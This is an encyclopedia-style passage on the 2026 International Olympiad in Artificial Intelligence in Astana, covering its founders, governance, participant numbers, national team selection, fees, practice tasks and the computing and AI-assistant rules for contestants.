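# The third International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (Astana, August 2026)

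## What the Olympiad is and how it came to Astana

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students build and train machine-learning models. Its third edition took place in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August 2026. IOAI describes itself as the International Science Olympiad in artificial intelligence. The science olympiads began with the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1959 and now also cover physics, chemistry, biology, informatics, linguistics and other subjects. They all follow much the same pattern. Each country picks a small team of school students through its own competitions, the teams meet for about a week in a host city that changes every year, and the students work on hard problems under exam conditions.

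Students write proofs at the mathematical olympiad and algorithms at the informatics olympiad. An algorithm is an exact step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to reach a correct answer. IOAI contestants also write code, but most of it trains a model on data.

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. A farmer might want a program that tells healthy leaves from diseased ones in photographs. Nobody can list in code everything that makes a leaf look diseased, but a developer can collect thousands of photographs labelled with the right answers. The developer then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program (the model) until its outputs mostly match those labels. These labelled photographs are the training data. The developer keeps other photographs back as test data, to measure how often the model is right about leaves it wasn't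 trained on. Testing it on the training data would be worthless, because a model can score perfectly there by storing the answers and then fail on every new leaf.

The leaf problem belongs to computer vision, the part of the field that deals with images and video. Natural language processing deals with human language, in tasks such as translation or sorting product reviews into positive and negative. In either area, a student may train a model from scratch or take one that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapt it to a new task with a little more training. Success is a matter of degree, so one contestant's model may get 81 out of 100 leaves right and another's 84, and neither contestant can be sure how much higher a score is possible.

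### The founders, Burgas and Beijing

Five Bulgarians started the contest: Lora Dineva, Elena Marinova, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka. Four of them came from linguistics competitions, according to the biographies in IOAI's *The World's Best Students in AI Honoured* (2024). Velinov had led the Bulgarian team at the International Linguistics Olympiad almost continuously since 2003, and Gumnishka had won a gold medal there. Marinova came from the software business and had co-founded a European junior olympiad in informatics. The founders' legal entity, the non-profit LERAI Foundation, dates from December 2023, and the first teams arrived in Burgas, on the Black Sea, eight months later. Bulgaria had also hosted the first international olympiads in informatics (1989) and linguistics (2003), according to EPALE, the European Commission's platform for adult learning.

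The August 2024 edition in Burgas differed considerably from the one in Astana. Medals went to teams, and there were two sets. IOAI's *2024 Bulgaria* describes a Scientific Round in which teams trained new models. They had a month at home for three tasks and then eight hours on site for three more, one each in machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. In the Practical Round, they had four hours to produce images and video with existing AI tools, using a remix of a song by the Bulgarian pop star Maria Ilieva. The founders wanted to involve a local celebrity every year to draw the public into a conversation about AI.

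In Beijing in August 2025, the organisers dropped the pop song and introduced the format that the Astana Olympiad inherited. IOAI (2025) announced an Individual Contest of six problems over two six-hour days, after a month of ungraded practice at home, and a separate Team Challenge in which national teams would program robots, first in simulation and then on real machines. Abu Dhabi was to host next, and at the closing ceremony on 8 August the organisers handed the IOAI flag to representatives of the United Arab Emirates, according to IOAI's *Mountains Crossed, Friendships Endure* (2025).

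### Who runs the Olympiad

The highest body is a General Assembly, in which every accredited country or territory has one vote. It meets at least once a year, during the event. The International Board manages the Olympiad. It chooses the hosts, approves the contest rules and medal criteria, and sets the fees together with the LERAI Foundation. Under IOAI regulations, the Board has up to eleven members. One comes from the scientific committee, four represent the previous, current and next two hosts, the Assembly elects three, and LERAI holds three reserved seats.

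The International Scientific Committee (ISC), which works all year round, prepares the tasks and is responsible for their quality. During the event, some of its members, and other experts where necessary, form the International Jury, which judges the contestants' work. The ISC reports to the Board, which must approve the ISC's decisions, including its choice of chair. The host country provides an organising committee, which arranges accommodation, transport and venues, and a scientific committee, which tests and delivers the tasks on site.

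Formally, this is close to a federation of countries, but LERAI, the founders' organisation, has kept considerable power. It owns the Olympiad's name and logo, employs the staff, reviews the spending that the Board proposes, and may take over the entire management if the Board stops functioning for three months. In the Assembly, each LERAI member has three votes and each Board member has two. With a hundred delegations voting, these extra votes make little difference, and owning the name probably gives LERAI more influence.

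### A different olympiad with almost the same name

The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) is a separate and much smaller contest. Its first edition took place in Riyadh on 8–12 September 2024, less than a month after Burgas, with 90 students from 25 countries, according to Alpha News' *Armenian students win bronze medal at first International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2024). The second ended in Ljubljana on 27 February 2026 and had 98 students from 24 countries, according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). IRCAI, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, is a Slovenian institute under the auspices of UNESCO. It organised the Ljubljana contest with ACM Slovenia, and its director is also the IAIO's president.

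The content also differs. IAIO contestants sit a theoretical round in mathematics, logic, physics and data science, then a programming round on sustainability problems. The two contests are still easy to confuse, and the organisers have added to the confusion. In August 2024, IOAI's own statement on Burgas called that event the "First International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad", which is exactly the other contest's name. Some countries also enter both. In IOAI's *USA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Team Members Earned 3 Silver Medals*, the American organisers list selecting teams for IOAI and IAIO among their purposes. A medal "at the AI olympiad" may therefore come from a field of fewer than a hundred students or from one of more than four hundred and fifty.

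### From Abu Dhabi to Astana

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which had sponsored both earlier editions, was originally going to host the 2026 Olympiad on the same dates, 2–8 August. In a letter published on 21 March (IOAI, 2026), Marinova, the Board's chair, announced that the organisers and MBZUAI had jointly decided to relocate it. She cited "recent developments in the Middle East", said the contestants' safety was the priority, and described the move as a precaution, taken while everyone still hoped that the situation would settle.

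Marinova gave several reasons for choosing Kazakhstan: it was safe and easy to reach, its government backed the plan, the local organisers had run similar events and were ready to start, and the dates would not have to change. She cited the US State Department, which had Kazakhstan at its lowest warning level, and the British Foreign Office, which treated it as safe with ordinary precautions. She also said that most nationalities could get visas quickly online. The local organiser, the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED), had recently hosted the international olympiads in chemistry and biology and the world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university students.

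Marinova named no rival candidates and did not rank her criteria, although other countries had offered help. Experience seems to have weighed heavily, because the organisers had only nineteen weeks between the letter and the first day to find halls, accommodation, computers and volunteers for visitors from about a hundred countries. A federation that had recently organised events for chemists, biologists and programmers could start at once. The regulations leave the choice of host to the Board, so the member countries did not need to vote. Kazakhstan had already sent a team to the Olympiad in Burgas, and it now became the first Central Asian host.

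On 20 April IOAI (2026) announced that UNESCO had granted its patronage to the Astana edition. This was UNESCO's second such endorsement, after it allowed the Beijing organisers to use its emblem. In the highlights of its April community meeting, IOAI (2026) named two venues in Astana, a sports university and an AI centre. It also described joint work with UNESCO's AI ethics team on a lecture for the contestants in Astana and a teaching module on ethics, still in preparation, for the first round of the 2026/2027 national selections.

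### The week in Astana

IOAI based almost the whole programme at the Kazakh National University of Sports, with excursions to Alem.ai, the city's AI centre. The dates and times below come from the final timetable in IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*.

| Date | Contests | Rest of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 August | – | Arrival of the teams |
| 3 August | Compulsory practice round, 7:00–9:00; Team Challenge, first round, 15:00–20:00 | Opening ceremony at the Congress Center, 12:00–13:30 |
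| 4 August | Individual Contest, first day, 9:00–15:00 | General Assembly; discussion of the tasks with the jury; names of the ten Team Challenge finalists |
| 5 August | – | Visit to Alem.ai; UNESCO lecture; sport and sponsors' activities; deadline for appeals against first-day results |
| 6 August | Individual Contest, second day, 9:00–15:00 | Comic Con at the Barys Arena; discussion of the tasks; appeals until 23:00 |
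| 7 August | Team Challenge final at Alem.ai, 9:00–12:00 | Closing and awards ceremony, 16:00–18:00; party |
| 8 August | – | Departure |

Only the two days of the Individual Contest counted towards medals. The late-July version of IOAI's *Schedule* shows that students in GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment), IOAI's programme for countries with little olympiad history, worked on their own contest in the same hours. That version had the opening ceremony and the Team Challenge an hour earlier. With the later start, 3 August began with practice at seven in the morning, followed by a ceremony across town and then five hours of robot programming until eight in the evening. The first medal contest began at nine the next morning. By the end of the second contest day, a student had spent nineteen hours at the computer in four days.

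On both contest days, the team leaders started translating the tasks into their students' languages at five in the morning. They then stayed in quarantine until half an hour after the contest began, so that they could not tell contestants about the problems.

### How many students took part

Published figures for Astana range from 465 to "more than 500" people and from 103 to 110 countries. Much of the variation is because the reports were published on different dates and use the word "participants" loosely. IOAI's regulations define participants as everyone present at an event, including team leaders, observers and guests. Contestants are the team members who competed on at least one day.

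The large round attendance figures date from around the opening. As the teams arrived, *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (DKNews.kz, 2026) reported more than 120 registered teams from 103 countries and territories, and said the organisers expected nearly 500 people, including mentors and delegation leaders. On 3 August, *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (Kemelova, 2026) reported more than 500 school students from 106 countries. *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (Pokidaev, 2026) gave the same figures two days later, as did the city government's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (astana.kz, 2026) during the week. The three reports are worded so similarly that they probably draw on one announcement. Astana Hub (2026), a technology hub and the local partner, reported around 500 participants from 110 countries and territories,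 without explaining whom it counted.

Exact numbers came after the closing ceremony. On 12 August, Hetq's *Armenian High Schoolers Win Two Broze at AI Olympiad* reported 466 contestants from 108 countries and territories. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Turkish state research council TÜBİTAK on 21 August, reported 473 students from 108 countries. Neither figure includes mentors or jury members. Another count in circulation is 465 students from 105 countries. DKNews.kz's *IOAI 2026*, which named the winners, still gave a total of around 500 participants, mentors and jury members from 106 countries.

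That last description cannot be right if Hetq's number is correct. Each team has one leader and at most four students, so 466 students means at least 117 teams and 117 leaders. This fits the 120-odd registered teams, but it brings the total to more than 580 people, not counting jurors or observers. Five hundred looks like the number of students rounded up, which some writers later applied to students and adults together. Under IOAI's definition of a contestant, seven students who registered but never competed would explain the gap between 466 and 473, though nobody has published this explanation. The best figure is 466 contestants from 108 countries and territories, because it is precise and was published after the event, and TÜBİTAK gives the same number of countries.

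Announced and final numbers also differ for the earlier editions. For Beijing, IOAI announced 310 students in 80 teams from 63 countries and territories, but at the closing it counted 77 teams from 61. Seventy-seven teams of four make at most 308 students, so 310 cannot have competed. Two later accounts, NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) and Public Radio of Armenia's *Armenian student wins bronze at International AI Olympiad in Beijing*, both give 284 students, the latter from 60 countries. For Burgas, BNT News' *World's First Artificial Intelligence Olympiad Began in Burgas* reported that nearly 200 students in 44 teams from more than 40 countries were expected. IOAI's regulations give 41 teams from 32 countries. The same document lists 34 founding members. Leaving out El Salvador, which sent only an observer, and a team entered under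 the name of Letovo, a Moscow school, gives 32.

| Edition | Students | Teams | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgas 2024 | nearly 200 | 41 | 32 |
| Beijing 2025 | 284 | 77 | 60 or 61 |
| Astana 2026 | 466 | more than 120 | 108 |

The student count for Burgas is the least reliable in the table. If teams were limited to four members then, as they have been since, the 41 teams had at most 164 students, so "nearly 200" must be an overestimate or include some adults.

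The reported growth of 64 per cent between Beijing and Astana is correct, as the figure rose from 284 to 466. Pokidaev got "more than 60%" by comparing the opening-day figure of over 500 with the 310 announced for Beijing. Both of his figures were too high by a similar proportion, so his result was still close. Comparing 466 with 310 would understate the growth, at only 50 per cent.

The number of countries rose by between 77 and 80 per cent, faster than the number of students, and the average delegation shrank from about 4.7 students to 4.3. New countries account for more of the growth than bigger teams do. IOAI states in its regulations that it aims to match the established science olympiads in the number of participating countries and the level of its tasks. With 108 countries in its third year, it has matched them in participation, since the mathematical olympiad usually draws a little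 over a hundred.

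## How countries join and choose their students

IOAI accredits an organiser in each country or territory, and that organiser selects and registers the team. IOAI does not deal with students or schools directly.

### Accreditation

Under the regulations that IOAI (2025) released in July 2025, an organiser applies through a form on the website and names at least two people whom the Board can reach by WhatsApp or a similar service. The Board has a month to approve the request or send a questionnaire. If it sends one, the organiser has a month to return it, and the Board then has another month to decide. The Board can accept the organiser, accept it with small changes or for a limited time, or refuse. A first application is free.

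Most of the conditions concern how a country selects its students. All students in the country must be able to take part, and nobody may make a profit at any stage. Organisers may charge small fees to recover costs such as travel and accommodation. The Board can visit the organiser if there are signs that students are paying substantial sums.

The Board can withdraw accreditation from an organiser that leaves more than three messages unanswered over three months, departs from the selection process it described, or misses two Olympiads in a row. It can also give a country's accreditation to a rival applicant if the two organisations fail to agree and the Board thinks the applicant would serve IOAI better. Its decisions are final. Most countries had no AI olympiad three years ago, and any club or company can found one, so this rule gives the Board considerable influence over who represents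 a country. Newcomers that enter GAITE, the contest with hints, skip accreditation and go straight to registration.

The organisers listed in IOAI's *Countries & territories* include the education ministries of Bulgaria and Vietnam, the computer science department at Cambridge for the United Kingdom, and a school, Aitchison College, for Pakistan. Companies are the organisers in Cyprus (the software maker JetBrains) and Ukraine (the education company A+). Several countries choose their teams through older olympiads. Egypt and Cuba use their selection for the informatics olympiad, Romania draws on prizewinners in mathematics, informatics, linguistics and other subjects, and the Isle of Man relies on its linguistics olympiad. The regulations permit this if the contest is nationwide and in a related field.

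### How much of the world has joined

On 30 June 2026, IOAI had 131 accredited countries and territories, and 106 of them had registered for Astana. The slides for IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) give the 131 as 68 per cent of the world's countries and territories, based on the 193 members of the United Nations.

The 131 places on the June list are not all UN members, because IOAI also accredits places outside the UN. Seven of these were on the list: Hong Kong, Macau, Chinese Taipei, the Isle of Man, Puerto Rico, Kosovo and Palestine. Without them, the list covers 124 of the 193 UN members, or 64 per cent. It also includes seven GAITE countries, which do not go through accreditation under IOAI's regulations. Excluding those too leaves 117 members, or 61 per cent. When registration closed, IOAI quoted Marinova giving a higher figure, "almost 70% of UN member states". The slides also claim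 that 90 per cent of the world's population lives in the accredited places. Counting the seven non-members affects that figure much less, because together they have only about 40 million people.

Roughly a fifth of the accredited places, including Ireland, Lithuania and Qatar, had not registered. The number taking part rose from 106 to 108 by August, as Denmark, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates joined and Mauritius dropped out.

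### The model for a national olympiad

IOAI requires a national olympiad (NOAI) to be free. In exceptional cases, it may charge a small fee that it can waive for those unable to pay. Beyond that, countries can choose their own format. IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI* offers a ready-made format that the Brazilian organisers developed.

The selection process has four phases. The first is an online multiple-choice test on the basics of AI, its history and its ethics. Students need no prior knowledge, may look things up during the test and can take it on a phone. The organisers suggest letting more than 60 per cent through. The second phase is a test in the same format with harder questions, and only the top 20 to 30 per cent should pass. If 1,000 students sit the first test, about 120 to 180 would reach the third phase, where they get a dataset and have a week to analyse it and submit their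 answers. About ten go on to a final phase of training and selection, which each country designs for itself, preferably around past IOAI tasks.

The first two phases exist to attract students and involve nothing like the model-building in Astana. Ukraine's first round had the same purpose. According to A+'s *National AI Olympiad*, it was a free online multiple-choice test of digital and media literacy, open from 17 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. Singapore sets a tougher quiz, with 300 multiple-choice questions in three hours, or 36 seconds each. The top 150 students then answer theory questions and program in Python.

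### Five national systems

| Country | Open stage | Middle stages | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 52,260 registrations for the qualifying round, autumn 2025 | Main round and final of the national olympiad; separate three-day qualifier for the team camp | 60 students at a camp in May 2026, 8 chosen |
| Brazil | More than 716,000 entrants in the first edition; 965,000 by the latest count | Online tests, then practical work in two steps | 28 students in the first edition, 4 chosen |
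| Japan | Ten-day data science contest | Top 10 per cent: written reports and interviews | 8 students at the Asia-Pacific olympiad, 4 chosen |
| Poland | Online round for all secondary-school students | Second round in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław | National final |
| United States | Open first round | Nearly 200 students at Harvard and MIT, April 2026 | Camp at Harvard in June |

Brazil has by far the most entrants, and their number grew by about a third between the two counts. Its first edition had more than 716,000 entrants for four places, or one place for every 179,000 students. This ratio makes the contest look harder than it was, because most entrants only signed up for an introductory quiz. Japan starts with a ten-day contest in which students have to build models, so it immediately loses the students Brazil's first test is meant to attract. The number of entrants shows how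 widely an olympiad reaches into schools, but it is poor evidence of how strong the four selected students are.

Russia runs a mass olympiad and selects its international team separately. The olympiad is open to grades 8 to 11, the last four years of school. HSE University's *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open* (2025) lists the dates for the season before Astana: a qualifying round from 29 September to 4 October 2025, a main round in mid-October and a final on 17–21 November. Technology companies such as VK and T-Bank supplied the data for the tasks. Winners get extra points when they apply to Russian universities, and many students enter for that reason alone.

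The Russian organisers counted 72,316 registrations for a training round and 52,260 for the qualifying round. Many students probably appear in both figures, so the two can't simply be added. After plagiarism checks, the organisers disqualified 977 students, or 1.9 per cent of those registered for the qualifying round. If some registered students never started, the share among those who handed in work was higher. The following season, for the 2027 Olympiad, drew more than 68,000 applications, and 3,540 people reached the main round, according to *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026), a report in the Russian teachers' newspaper Учительская газета. That is about one in nineteen, and 593 of the 3,540 were students at vocational colleges.

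Central University in Moscow, the accredited organiser, chose Russia's team of eight for Astana at a camp in May 2026. Its selection criteria combined the camp results with points for other olympiads since June 2025, counting only a student's best result in each. Central University said that judges could also reward an original approach in some cases. The university held the camp jointly with the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies working on AI. According to the Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026) Has Been Selected* (2026), sixty students from 23 cities worked on twelve problems in more than 30 hours of competition and heard thirteen lectures, many of them from company experts. The Alliance also mentions "140 hours of continuous work", which must refer to the whole length of the seven-day camp, including nights.

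The USA–North America AI Olympiad is open to students in the United States and Canada but selects only one team, Team USA. The top students in its in-person round on 4–5 April go to the camp that decides the team. Canada took part in Burgas but has no organiser on IOAI's list and had no team in Astana.

In Hong Kong, more than 800 students entered the preliminary round for 2026, 25 reached the final, 12 went on to training and 8 made the delegation. Kazakhstan, the host, also began its selection online, then put the 40 strongest students through further rounds, according to DKNews.kz.

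### Regional contests

Regional olympiads sit between the national olympiads and IOAI, and most countries can treat them as practice. IOAI divides the world into four regions, roughly following the UN's groups. Africa and Asia-Pacific held olympiads in 2026, and Europe and the Americas are due to hold theirs in 2027. A country with IOAI accreditation can enter its regional olympiad without applying again.

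Africa has changed the make-up of the Olympiad more than any other region. Tunisia was the only African country to send a team to Burgas in 2024, while 29 of the 39 countries that IOAI assigns to the region were on the June list for Astana. The African Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (AOAI) took place in Sousse, Tunisia, on 9–12 April, with some contestants online.

China hosted the Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (APOAI) on 13–20 June, again with the option of competing remotely. Contestants from 18 countries had six hours for four problems, a much shorter test than the two days in Astana. Japan also used it as the last stage of selection, sending eight students and picking four of them for IOAI. IOAI urges countries to settle their teams at least two months before the event, which in 2026 meant early June, so Japan chose its team late. The American camp was also late.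 Late selection gives students more time to improve, but it leaves less time to get visas and less time before the At-home round, the ungraded practice for Astana, which began on 1 July.

The Asia-Pacific region also includes Russia, which will host the next APOAI in April 2027. AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year* (2026), which reports the Russian victory in Astana, calls the 2026 event in China the first APOAI. But IOAI's regulations date the first Asia-Pacific contest to 2024/25. That contest was entirely online, so the 2026 event was probably the first held in person.

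The Russian camp in May was also a smaller regional contest, the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI). Russians competed on site and everyone else competed online or at a venue in their own country, according to Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*. Accounts differ on whether the contest's 164 candidates from 17 countries include the 60 Russians at the camp. Bernardo's *Philippines among top 3 nations in AI Olympiad* gives a total of 224 competitors, which is exactly 60 plus 164, so the 164 do not include the Russians. The Philippine team came third, behind Russia and Romania, in a ranking by the average score of each country's three best students.

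### Age, team size and fees

Contestants in Astana had to be 20 or younger on 1 July 2026 and to have attended primary or secondary school full time on or after 1 December 2025. Students who had just finished school could therefore enter, including those in countries where the school year ends in December. Home-schooled students could enter if they were still working towards a diploma on that date. Countries must open their selection contests to all residents who go to school there, whatever their nationality.

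In 2026, each country could enter two teams, each with up to four contestants and an adult leader, but paid more for the second. These are the fees in euros from IOAI's *Registration*:

| Registration period | First team | Second team | One observer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 December 2025 – 31 January 2026 | 1,550 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 February – 30 April 2026 | 2,100 | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| 1 May – 1 June 2026 | 2,600 | 3,700 | 1,800 |

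The team fee covered six nights' lodging for five people, plus meals, airport transfers and the programme. A country's first team paid 310 euros per person if it registered early, while a single observer, who received the same meals and lodging, paid more than the whole team. IOAI clearly charges first teams much less than additional teams to bring in as many countries as possible. But a country that needed until May to raise the money paid 1,050 euros more than one that had it in January. The fee did not cover flights, visas or insurance, and for distant countries five air tickets would easily exceed it. Early registration ended seven weeks before IOAI moved the event to Astana, so the first teams to pay had signed up for Abu Dhabi.

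When registration closed, 103 countries and territories had registered more than 120 teams, according to IOAI, so at least 18 of them had entered a second team. Forty countries and territories, more than a third of those registered, were to receive financial assistance. A year earlier, IOAI had announced aid for more than 15 teams. For 2026, IOAI did not say how much each delegation would get or whether the money would cover flights.

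### Paid camps and unequal training

After Astana, IOAI's home page carried a statement that IOAI neither organises nor charges for training camps, workshops or other paid preparation outside its official programme. IOAI says such courses are optional and that attending or skipping one does not affect a student's "eligibility, selection, registration or participation". It names no company and gives no reason for the statement, but it probably issued it because some students or parents had come to believe that a paid course could help them onto a team.

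Under IOAI's regulations, students cannot buy a place, but they can pay for practice, which usually helps them do better in a selection round. The regulations forbid profit during the selection itself. A private course that runs alongside a free national olympiad is not a stage of the selection, and IOAI does not ban such courses. IOAI publishes past tasks and learning materials for free, so any student with a good internet connection can work through them, but a coach who can explain why a model fails is much harder to find.

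Russia is the best-documented case of intensive coaching. After the May camp, its eight students had two months of individual training, for which the organisers mention no fee. The AI Alliance lists among their coaches two people with the top rank on Kaggle (a machine-learning competition website), a researcher from Huawei and a doctoral student at Queen Mary University of London. In Cyprus, the company JetBrains provides the coaching. It has drawn on people with Russian olympiad experience, including a student who took part in Russia's selection for the 2025 team, and is looking for sponsors to support the Cypriot contestants. Such coaching depends on employers and universities that can lend their staff.

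How a country chooses its team does not depend only on its wealth. El Salvador picks its team through an informatics olympiad and a year of weekly classes and exams. On its advice page for national organisers, IOAI says there is no correlation between a country's GDP and its performance at olympiads, citing a 2020 study of the informatics olympiad by Ali Sharifi, who now chairs the ISC. Sharifi found that richer countries, measured by GDP per person, took part more often but did not rank higher. A study of the chemistry olympiad in 2024 also found no link between wealth and ranking.

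These results give poorer countries a reason to enter, but they are weaker evidence of equal access than IOAI suggests. The rankings include only countries that sent a team, and a poor country that sends one probably has an unusually good programme, like El Salvador's. Both studies also concern older subjects, such as informatics, which contestants can practise on almost any computer. Training larger models takes graphics processors that many schools do not have.

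Comparing countries also cannot show who gets a chance within each one. Russia's national olympiad is open to every school, yet six of the eight students Russia sent to Astana came from the Letovo school in Moscow or from lyceums, which offer advanced teaching. Two of the six attended the same lyceum in Novosibirsk.

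## Tasks and conditions of the individual contest

Students began preparing for the Individual Contest with the At-home round, three practice tasks that the ISC released on 1 July. They could submit solutions until 15 July.

After its June meeting with the national organisers, IOAI (2026) explained that the ungraded round introduced the themes of the first contest day and let teams try out the platform, the website where contestants read tasks, run code and submit work. IOAI accepted feedback and appeals until 17 July and planned a meeting on 22 July to review them. That left thirteen days to fix any problems before hundreds of students logged in at once.

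According to Pokidaev, students have a month for these tasks. This fits a fifteen-day round, because almost five weeks passed between the release and the first contest day, and students could keep experimenting after submissions closed. In 2025, the IOAI expected each contestant to do the tasks alone and gave every team an account with enough computing power (IOAI, 2025). Nobody can check who helps a student at home, but such help does no direct harm because the scores don't count.

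### Two of the practice tasks

In one of the 2026 tasks, students trained a model to steer a delivery robot to a package and then to the correct destination while avoiding obstacles. If the package is at the left end of a corridor and the destination is at the right end, the robot has to go left before it picks up the package and right afterwards. When the model's input is only the robot's position and a map, the training examples pair the same input with opposite moves, so the student has to add an input that records whether the robot is carrying the package.

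Another task was a version of Twenty Questions. The student's program had to identify a hidden animal, one of roughly 1,400, by asking at most 15 yes-or-no questions. Asking about one animal at a time would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. A question that is true of exactly half of the remaining animals eliminates half of them whatever the answer is. Eleven such questions would be enough, because they can distinguish up to 2^11, or 2,048, animals.

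That leaves four spare questions, which the program needs because few real questions divide the animals evenly. Even if every answer leaves the larger group, fifteen questions are enough as long as that group is never more than about 62 per cent of the remaining animals, because 1,400 × 0.617^15 is about 1.

To choose good questions, the program needs estimates of how each animal would fit the possible answers, and a language model can provide them, for example by estimating whether an animal lays eggs or lives in water. Some estimates will be wrong, and "does it live in water?" has no clear answer for a frog. A program that permanently eliminates animals may eliminate the right one at the first doubtful question. Giving each animal a probability and adjusting it after every answer is safer. If the estimates are right nine times in ten, an answer that doesn't fit an animal cuts its probability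 by eight-ninths relative to an animal that does fit, but later answers can raise it again.

The first contest day builds on the practice tasks without repeating them. *awesome ioai tasks*, a list that volunteers maintain on GitHub, shows how this worked in 2024. At home, teams altered the internal numbers of an image generator so that a request for a giraffe produced a zebra and vice versa. On site, they had to make it add a hydrant to any picture of a cow without removing the cow. In the language task, teams first trained a classifier on enciphered text in an unknown language, then had to extend a similar classifier to two more classes. For the third task, the jury changed the data, the model and the type of problem. A memorised solution was therefore of little use, but a team that understood its own code from July had a head start.

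### Six hours at the computer

The contestants tried out the hall and its computers in the practice round on 3 August. In Beijing a year earlier, the practice session was also when contestants could ask for permission to use their own keyboard, mouse or medical device.

The next morning, contestants entered the hall between 8:15 and 8:45 and started at nine. An IOAI task normally consists of a dataset, code for a baseline solution, and a statement that explains the problem and how success is measured. The baseline code loads the data and makes a simple attempt at the problem, so everyone can produce a valid submission early.

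The diseased leaves can again serve as an example, this time with 2,000 labelled photographs. A careful contestant looks at the data first. If 1,800 of the leaves are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" every time is right in 90 per cent of cases and completely useless. The task setters may therefore choose another measure, such as the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of the diseased leaves that it finds):

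F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that finds no diseased leaves has zero recall and therefore an F1 score of zero. When a task is scored by F1, a contestant who trains for plain accuracy is optimizing the wrong measure.

Two thousand pictures are usually too few to train a large network from scratch. A contestant would normally take a network already trained on more than a million photographs, such as ResNet, and replace its last layer. The contestant then sets aside 400 of the leaf photographs for testing and trains the network briefly on the other 1,600. If the model gets 99 per cent of the training photographs right but only 80 per cent of the test photographs, it is overfitting, which means it is memorising answers instead of learning a rule. Adding flipped and cropped copies of the training photographs or stopping the training earlier may help. If the model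 does poorly on both sets, the contestant needs a stronger model or longer training.

Contestants in Astana wrote Python, mostly in Jupyter Notebook, a program that keeps code, results and notes on one page. Under the IOAI (2025) rules, contestants in Beijing submitted code, trained models or predictions, depending on the task, and had to finish all training within the six hours.

During the Beijing contest, students could see how each submission scored on a validation dataset. They could also see the baseline's score and the best score anyone had reached so far, but no names or rankings. People outside the hall could follow the live leaderboard. The jury used a separate test dataset for the results after the contest.

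This second dataset protects the result against luck, since a contestant who keeps resubmitting until the score rises may only be picking the luckiest version. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 examples and a contestant tries twenty versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 85 per cent. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the one with the highest score will look about two points better than it is.

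Contestants have six hours for three tasks, an average of two hours each, including the time to read the statement and find mistakes in the code. The length of a training run therefore limits how many runs they can complete. In IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, an invitation to propose problems for 2027, the ISC asks for tasks that run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor. A student who trained models without a break could fit in twelve ten-minute runs per task, but only four half-hour runs.

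The contestants also worked through lunch. On both contest days, IOAI scheduled a midday meal only for team leaders and observers. Contestants' breakfast ended at 8:15 and their next scheduled meal was at 19:00, although the organisers of the previous olympiad, in Beijing, had provided snacks and water in the hall.

### Computers, software and help from AI

IOAI updated the technical conditions for Astana in an appendix to the contest rules. The appendix covers the platform, libraries, language models, hardware and pretrained models, permitted websites and limits on evaluation. The next paragraphs describe the conditions for Beijing, some of which may have changed in 2026.

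The organisers gave all contestants in Beijing equivalent laptops. Contestants did the heavy computing on remote graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and can shorten training from hours to minutes. Each contestant had the same GPU resources, with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, through the Bohrium platform. That is plenty for adapting a medium-sized model but far too little for training a large language model.

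Contestants used Python 3.12.7 and a fixed set of libraries (packages of ready-made code), including PyTorch for neural networks, scikit-learn for older methods, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM for tables of data, and Transformers for language models. They could not install others, according to IOAI's Beijing task collection. The organisers left out TensorFlow and Keras, the main alternatives to PyTorch, so students who had learned with those had to switch to PyTorch before the contest.

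Contestants could visit only the documentation pages of PyTorch, scikit-learn, NumPy and Python, the Python package index, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and a translation site. They could not log in or post questions. In the same rules, IOAI also says the machines had no internet connection, which probably means that contestants could read these pages but not download anything from them. Contestants could use pretrained models that came with the installed libraries, such as ResNet.

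Students in Beijing could also use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Each query could have up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,000 English words. IOAI banned all other chatbots and coding assistants, and contestants could not call outside AI services from their code unless the task specified it. The contestants' oath includes a promise of "collaborating ethically with AI". Giving everyone the same weak assistant is a reasonable compromise. GPT-4o-mini can explain an error message or supply the name of a forgotten function, which helps students with less programming experience most, but it is much less reliable at finding an original approach.

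By August 2026 that model was two years old. The choice of assistant also mattered more in Astana than in Beijing, because newer AI systems could have done most of a contestant's work. They had become good enough for IOAI to open a separate track in which they attempted the students' tasks without human help.

The 2025 rules set no general limit on how often a contestant could submit. In Astana, IOAI (2026) limited AI systems to 50 submissions per problem, each with a target running time of under 30 minutes. Their environment was "analogous" to the students', but students may not have had the same submission limit.

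In Beijing, the organisers watched and recorded every screen. Students had to leave phones, calculators, books and earphones outside, though they could bring a small mascot. They could ask only yes-or-no questions about a task, and the committee shared any substantial answer with everyone. A student whose computer froze raised a coloured card and could ask for extra time, which began as soon as the contest ended.

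### Translation before the contest

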